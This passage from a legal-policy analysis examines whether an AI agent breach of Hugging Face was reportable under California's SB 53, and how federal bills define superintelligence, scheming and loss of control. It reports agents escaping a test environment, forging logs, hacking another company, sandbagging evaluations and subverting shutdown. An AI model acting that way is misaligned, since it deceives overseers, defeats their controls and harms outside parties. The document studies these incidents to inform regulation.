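The exclusion is narrower than that. It appears only in the fourth category, so a death during a test would still be reportable under one of the others. It also applies only when the developer designed the test to bring out "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Suppose a company tests an agent by asking it to hide a file from the company's monitoring software. If the agent succeeds, the company doesn't have to report it. But if an agent forges its logs during a test of its hacking skills, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to bring out deception.

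Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this element arguably met. The test measured hacking on specific tasks in a controlled environment, and as far as they know, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. The test environment was there to contain the exercise and was not one of its targets. This counts against a possible reply from OpenAI that running a hacking test means inviting a model to defeat all controls, including OpenAI's own.

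### How much riskier is "materially increased"?

According to Arnold and Llerena, the third element is the hardest to satisfy. They argue that better autonomous hacking raises the potential for harm, but that most improvements in AI models do too. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The opposing view is also reasonable. The breach involved two of the three kinds of dangerous conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. It fell short of the definition only in scale. Agents that can falsify their own logs might also conceal a much worse attack until it is too late to stop.

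The law also doesn't set a baseline for "increased". Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its agents will cause a billion-dollar cyberattack at 1 in 100,000 before an incident and 1 in 20,000 afterwards. The risk is five times higher but still very small, so the developer could defend either reporting the incident or not reporting it. It has a reason not to report, because a report must explain why the incident qualifies, which in this category means telling the state that its model has become more likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

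Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't judge deception or increased risk without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Their criticism fits the July breach, because the evidence about the faked logs became public more than a month after OpenAI's announcement.

The state's own assessment is also weaker because it came before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The faked logs make the case for a duty to report stronger than it was that day, but the third element is still too uncertain to show that OpenAI broke the law.

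The breach would fit the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident only as serious harm to property, and LawAI notes that "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines, like the Code of Practice, also count serious cybersecurity breaches, which arguably include attacks by a model. On that broader reading, the EU required the report that OpenAI filed.

### How the definition became so narrow

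Legislators had considered a broader trigger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to the bill "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee doesn't name the categories, but they are most likely stolen weights and loss of control, since both now require death or bodily injury.

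The change fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for the reporting duty. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wrote that timely reports let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A report made only after a death gives the government little early warning. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and did not mention injuries. A reader who relied on the press release would have expected the law to cover the Hugging Face breach.

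A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrower reach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the text, and there are good reasons for some limit. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. Suppose a company runs two million agent tasks a month and an agent tries to get around a restriction in 1 of every 1,000. If each attempt were reportable, the company would file 2,000 reports a month. If only five of them mattered, state officials would have to find one important report in every 400.

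A broad reporting duty could also discourage good testing. A company that looks hard for dangerous behavior finds more of it, so it would file more reports than a careless competitor and might attract more suspicion. Companies may also fear that reports will expose trade secrets, although SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests.

These arguments support a reporting threshold, but not one that excludes an attack on another company. Such attacks are much rarer than cheating on a test, and reporting one takes little work. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. According to LawAI, the law doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

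Even a mandatory report might therefore have given the state less information than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. But voluntary disclosure has limits too. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

Members of the public, as well as developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents to the state through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have used it, but SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports and only permits it to review those from the public. A victim also may not know at first that the attacker was an AI company's model.

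### What OpenAI and Wiener asked for

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development and described the incidents that the law should cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's description of these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

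This wording covers the Hugging Face breach, which had just embarrassed OpenAI, and follows it closely. It drops the tests of deception and catastrophic risk, and the word "could" suggests that it also includes failed attacks. But it protects only outsiders' confidential information. It wouldn't cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, or one that shut down another company's website without reading any private data.

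The Next Web also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to amend the law.

Wiener became more critical of the compromise as further incidents became public. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. In early September he and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

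He also told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. The bill did include autonomous behavior that no user had requested, and it didn't require proof of deception. But an incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as it can under SB 53. The bill's outside audits would probably have made more difference, because an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May.

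### California's November 2026 report

Governor Gavin Newsom responded on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency, which oversees many of the state's administrative departments, until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider defining critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents," including those that large developers had recently reported. It also had to consider requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and placing independent auditors inside AI companies.

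This instruction lets drafters check a new definition against the known incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But most of those incidents involved agents breaking into computer systems, so a definition that fits them all could still miss a model that quietly sabotages safety research.

The state released the agency's report on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main recommendations:

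- expand the reporting of safety incidents
- set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
- require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement

The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". Taken literally, this description would exclude a company where AI agents did nearly all the design work but an engineer approved each step. Legislators would have to decide how much human input is enough to fall outside the definition, as California's privacy agency did for automated decisions.

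The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which the law can't do well if it doesn't cover events like this one.

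### Reporting surprises and failed safeguards

Arnold and Llerena would instead start by asking which events would most change what the government or the public knows about AI risks. Their candidates are events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. To keep the volume manageable, companies could combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports.

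LawAI's recommendations to the state propose a list of observable events that developers would report whether or not harm resulted. These include unauthorized access to an unreleased model's weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, so coverage of OpenAI's unreleased model would not depend on how much compute it had used.

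All but the first of these cases are invented:

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's August wording | LawAI's proposal | Surprise or failed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An agent leaves its test environment openly and then does nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A thief copies an unreleased model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
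| A filter blocks an agent's attempt to steal another company's files | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered as a near miss | Covered if the attempt was unexpected |

"Unexpected" is a hard word to enforce because the developer knows best what it expected and can later claim it foresaw the behavior. A second breach is also less surprising than the first, so reports could become rarer as the behavior became more common. Arnold and Llerena accept some of this, since they think well-understood events matter less and want regulators to be able to adjust the categories. But a regulator may still need to know how often such breaches happen.

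A failed safeguard is easier to verify because it doesn't depend on what anyone expected. OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, and they got onto it. NIST and two security agencies took a similar approach in October in their voluntary definition of a control incident. That definition would cover the breach because nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The test also has a gap, because a company that never confined its agents would have no failed confinement to report. LawAI's list would still cover the resulting cyberattack, and its proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. The baseline standards in California's November report could narrow the gap further by requiring every developer to have safeguards.

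## Bills in Congress that define superintelligence and catastrophe

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the attack on Hugging Face when they announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The bill would ban some AI systems outright. It and three other federal proposals, none of which is law, try to define superintelligence, loss of control or catastrophe.

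| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What would trigger government action |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | Developing an advanced model |
| Bipartisan House draft | Released as a draft in June 2026 | "Catastrophic" risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In Congress since September 2026 | Human-level ability, the ability to disempower humanity, or one listed trait |
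| Anthropic's draft bill | Shown privately to lawmakers, according to press reports in October 2026 | An imminent risk of mass casualties or damage |

The two bills already in Congress will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. The ban faces long odds under Republican control, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

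### Two definitions of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers a system that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

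The first definition covers less capable systems than the word "superintelligence" usually does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the industry calls a system that only equals human reasoning artificial general intelligence (AGI). The sponsors' summary includes systems that "match" humans, so it extends a ban on superintelligence to AGI.

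Other accounts of the bill set a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the version introduced on September 23 as covering a system that beats humans in "most" domains or tasks. Sanders wrote of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. These differences would matter in court, because a model could match people at many tasks for years before it was smarter than every human.

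### Which humans, and how many tasks?

To apply the first definition, someone has to choose the people, the tasks and the measure of success. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 200 cognitive tasks, from translating a contract to planning a bus timetable. (The figures are invented.)

| Compared with | Tasks on which the model does at least as well | Share | "Most" tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 178 | 89% | Yes |
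| A typical professional in the relevant field | 112 | 56% | Yes |
| The best person at each task | 31 | 16% | No |

The model is the same in every row, but whether it is legal depends on the comparison group. It also depends on which tasks are tested. If the laboratory adds 40 tasks the model does badly, such as managing a year-long project, the model matches professionals at only 112 of 240 tasks (47%), which is no longer "most". "A broad range" is even less definite, since 31 tasks in 20 different fields could count as broad.

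How to measure performance is also an open question. A model might write a slightly worse legal brief than a lawyer but finish it in two minutes instead of two days. Whether that matches human performance depends on how much speed counts. It's also unclear whether the human in the comparison may use a computer. If so, the standard rises as people get better tools, including AI.

The words "can easily be modified" extend the definition to models that don't meet it when the developer tests them. Executive Order 14110 used similar wording to define dual-use models, mostly for reporting purposes. Under the bill, a developer would be guilty of a crime if it misjudged what a modification could do. Suppose a model does badly at year-long projects because it forgets earlier work, and a customer fixes this in an afternoon by connecting it to a database. A prosecutor could argue that the model was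 always easy to modify, even though its developer never made the change.

A 2020 Senate bill described "general AI" as a notional future system with behavior "at least as advanced as a person" across cognitive, emotional and social behaviors, according to Nixon Peabody's *Congressional activity on artificial intelligence is heating up* (2020). The loose definition did little harm because the bill proposed a committee to advise the government about such systems. The 2026 bill would make prison sentences depend on a similar comparison with human ability.

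### The ability to disempower humanity

The second definition avoids the problem of choosing tasks, but nobody can directly test whether a system meets it. Evaluators can measure parts of the ability, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, but they then have to judge whether those parts are enough for a successful takeover, and experts who agree on every score could still disagree about that.

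The reference to the US government broadens the definition. Few acts would count as "overthrowing" a government, but running an effective disinformation campaign before an election could count as "undermining" one. A court might limit "undermining" to acts on the scale of disempowering humanity, since the summary presents it as an example of such disempowerment.

Both definitions concern what a system can do, whatever its goals. A superintelligent system that always obeyed its operators would be just as illegal as one that tried to escape. The sponsors have a reason to disregard goals, because tests can't yet show that a very capable system is reliably aligned. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposes a permanent ban by one country but says a temporary pause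 may be necessary until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He treats alignment as a problem researchers might solve, while the permanent ban would stay in force even if they did.

### The precursor traits

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also bans systems that aren't superintelligent if they have any of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill calls each of these a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, including inside a company.

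The list begins with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors' summary names subverting shutdown commands as another dangerous capability that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence should have developers remove.

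These traits are easier to test than general human-level ability. An evaluator can give a model a shutdown command 1,000 times and count how often it interferes. But without a minimum level, some of the traits describe ordinary software. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professional players partly by bluffing, which is a way of deceiving humans. A spam filter that adjusts itself as users mark messages modifies its own functions, at least in a weak sense. A court would probably exclude both, perhaps by reasoning that neither could lead to superintelligence, but it would then have to decide which kinds of deception could.

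Subverting shutdown is the trait closest to misalignment, and the word "capacity" makes the definition stricter than a rule about behavior. A model with enough knowledge of computers to disable its own off switch has the capacity even if it has never used it. Most advanced programming models probably have enough knowledge. If the law covered only models that resist shutdown when tested, a developer could comply by training the model not to resist.

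### Would the bill ban existing AI?

Reason argues that the bill would ban existing models, based partly on what its sponsors have said. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as banned traits, so by the sponsors' account the leading companies already have models that it would ban.

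Reason also cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If the rate exactly doubled, using AI raised it by more than 50%. People could disagree about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason points out that no such adverb limits the word "automate".

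A defendant could reply that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, from choosing questions to checking results. On that reading, "automate" would not cover a model that writes code for human researchers, although "greatly accelerate" might. This narrower reading is plausible because otherwise "greatly accelerate" would add little, but a company that relied on it would be taking a serious risk.

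Because the bill bans possession, it could also cover a university that has downloaded a capable open model to study its security flaws, since that model can hack. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", but a hospital's model could also have one of the listed traits.

Stopping the companies' current work is largely the sponsors' purpose. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI escaped human control and broke into other companies' systems. It also states that all three had promised to stop or delay work if their technology outgrew their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. Casar said that leaving companies to act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works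 in any other industry". According to Cappelletti, some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

The sponsors' evidence supports the pause better than the criminal ban on traits. The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which a developer can calculate in advance, and ends when the new department has staff and clear rules. According to Stan, a company would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The agency issuing charters could decide how much deception or research ability is too much, whereas under the ban on traits a developer might not know the limit until a jury decides.

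### Why a crime needs a clearer definition

Individuals who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as an order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But unlike someone building a bomb, who knows what the device is, an AI developer may not learn that a model can deceive people until after training it.

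The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids the government to punish people under a law that is too vague. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits, and it must give police, prosecutors and judges enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court tested for fair notice by asking whether people of common intelligence must guess at a law's meaning.

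Courts apply this rule more strictly to crimes than to most civil rules for businesses. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that unclear wording has less severe consequences when the penalty is civil. It also said that businesses can be expected to consult the law before acting and can often ask a regulator to clarify it. xAI's fair-notice complaint in Colorado was therefore harder to win than the same complaint would be from an engineer facing prison.

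The closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough, with little guidance on the estimate or the threshold. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence raises similar difficulties, because a jury would have to predict what a trait might lead to and decide what superintelligence is.

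The comparison has limits. In *Johnson*, the Court said it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury in an AI case could examine a real model and its test results. Criminal law also tolerates questions of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), which upheld criminal penalties for restraining trade, Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating how a jury will later judge such a question.

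Reason criticizes the bill for punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That standard protects a developer who had no idea that a model could hack, but it offers much less protection to one who knows exactly what the model can do and doesn't know whether the law forbids it. Since new abilities often appear unexpectedly in training, almost any developer of a leading model knows there is some risk of producing a banned trait.

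The training threshold for the pause would probably survive a legal challenge. The named traits have a reasonable chance of surviving one, especially if the new department defined them in rules before anyone was prosecuted. The general phrase "could lead to" would be the most vulnerable of the three if prosecutors applied it to a trait that isn't on the list. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying a test and a score for each trait, but developers could train around such a rule, and it would soon be out of date.

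### Scheming and loss of control in the Hawley bill

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program a year before the ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced on September 29 of that year, would create the program in the Department of Energy. It brings several terms from alignment research into a bill:

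- **Scheming behavior** is behavior by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding its abilities and goals or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown.
- **A loss-of-control scenario** includes a system acting against its instructions, exceeding the scope its designers or operators intended, pursuing different goals from theirs, or subverting shutdown.
- **Artificial superintelligence** must combine three features. It can work on its own for long periods towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and it may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control.

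Sanders and Casar's first definition requires only something like the second of these features. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is therefore narrower, and would exclude a highly intelligent system that couldn't act alone for long.

Their definition of scheming is broader than the one researchers commonly use, which covers only an AI that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A coding agent that falsely reports a finished task would fit the broader definition because it has deceived its operator, even if it has no hidden goal beyond appearing successful. The models that Bengio and colleagues describe, which scored lower when high scores would restrict their use, would also fit if they lowered their scores to hide their abilities. As with SB 53's "deceptive techniques", a tester would have to distinguish deception from error.

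The definition of loss of control comes closer to describing misalignment than anything in SB 53 or the articles of the EU AI Act. It doesn't require injury, and it refers to what designers or operators intended. It would cover the agent that went to the coin's old location, because that agent pursued a goal its designers didn't intend. But it also seems to cover a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100. The definition doesn't specify whose instructions count when the designer and the operator disagree.

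Such breadth matters less here than it would in a criminal ban, because the bill doesn't prohibit scheming. A covered developer must join the program and supply code, training data or model parameters on request. The department then tests how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes scheming and loss of control, and gives the developer a report. A developer that cooperates may release its model whatever the report contains, but one that refuses can't release it and must pay at least $1 million a day.

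Developers would have to take part once they take steps to start a training run, so the duty could cover unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. The department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including possible licensing, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Testing first would give Congress data on how often models scheme before it decided how much scheming to forbid. But a dangerous model could stay on sale while the department collected the data.

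### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft bill defines danger by the harm a model might cause. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), citing a Politico report, describes a power to act against a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm that meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a model creating or releasing a biological weapon, evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack.

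Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours after finishing its assessment. If it noticed the risk on the second day of a 30-day assessment, it would have until day 33 to report it. After that, the department could go to federal court, where a judge could block the model's release or halt its use.

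The main addition to SB 53's definition is the word "imminent", which makes the test much harder to meet. Suppose a model gives expert help with a pathogen, but a criminal would need eight months to grow and spread it. The risk is foreseeable on the day the model is released, but whether it is imminent depends on whether the judge looks at the model's release, after which someone could steal or copy it, or at the attack.

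Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies decide an acceptable body count and put a price on human life. Part of this criticism is unfair. Any law reserved for catastrophes needs a lower limit. A threshold of 50 wouldn't make it legal to kill 49 people, just as SB 53's doesn't, and victims could still sue. California legislators had also chosen the number before Anthropic used it.

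The criticism is stronger when applied to what the government could do below the threshold. The draft would reportedly prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model under this framework and override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. If a model were about to contribute to 40 deaths, the Commerce Department couldn't use this procedure to stop it, though Tech Times UK cautions that the government might have other legal routes. The threshold also doesn't account for probability. A near-certain risk of 40 deaths falls below it, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, or one expected death, might qualify.

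Developers could also pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Companies commonly pay their financial auditors this way, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to interpret "imminent" narrowly.

The bipartisan House draft from June would likewise require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. For three years, it would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That makes the federal definition of "catastrophic" more important. If Congress used SB 53's definition, the bill would probably not cover the hypothetical accident in which an agent cuts off a hospital's power by mistake, and states might have to wait three years to cover such accidents in laws on model development.

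### One model under four tests

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. The proposals would treat Astra very differently.

| Test | Result for Astra | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Probably banned | Which humans count |
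| Has any one precursor trait | Almost certainly banned, on the sponsors' account of today's models | How much of a trait is enough |
| Schemes or escapes control (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Tested if it is large enough to be covered, but still allowed on the market | None that affects its release |
| Poses an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Probably allowed | Whether evaluators find a specific route to mass harm |

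Under the first test, a prosecutor could quote Brockman's remark as evidence that OpenAI knew its model matched humans. That would give companies a reason to stop making such claims, and perhaps to stop running the comparisons behind them.

Safeguards also affect the ban's three tests differently. If OpenAI made Astra refuse every request for help with hacking or weapons, and the refusals held up under attack, the risk of mass harm would fall and a judge would have less reason to suspend it. The model would still match humans at the same tasks and have the capacity to hack. The harm test therefore rewards better safeguards, while the other two mainly reward building less capable models. That is an advantage as long as safeguards work and evaluators can foresee the danger. Neither was true at OpenAI in July, when the agents left their test environment and the company took nearly two weeks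 to discover the breach.

Casar has since proposed a bill for the next Congress that would address only recursive self-improvement. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But Reason found that the existing bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it, so the new bill's drafters would still have to decide how much of the research a model may do before the process counts as self-improvement.
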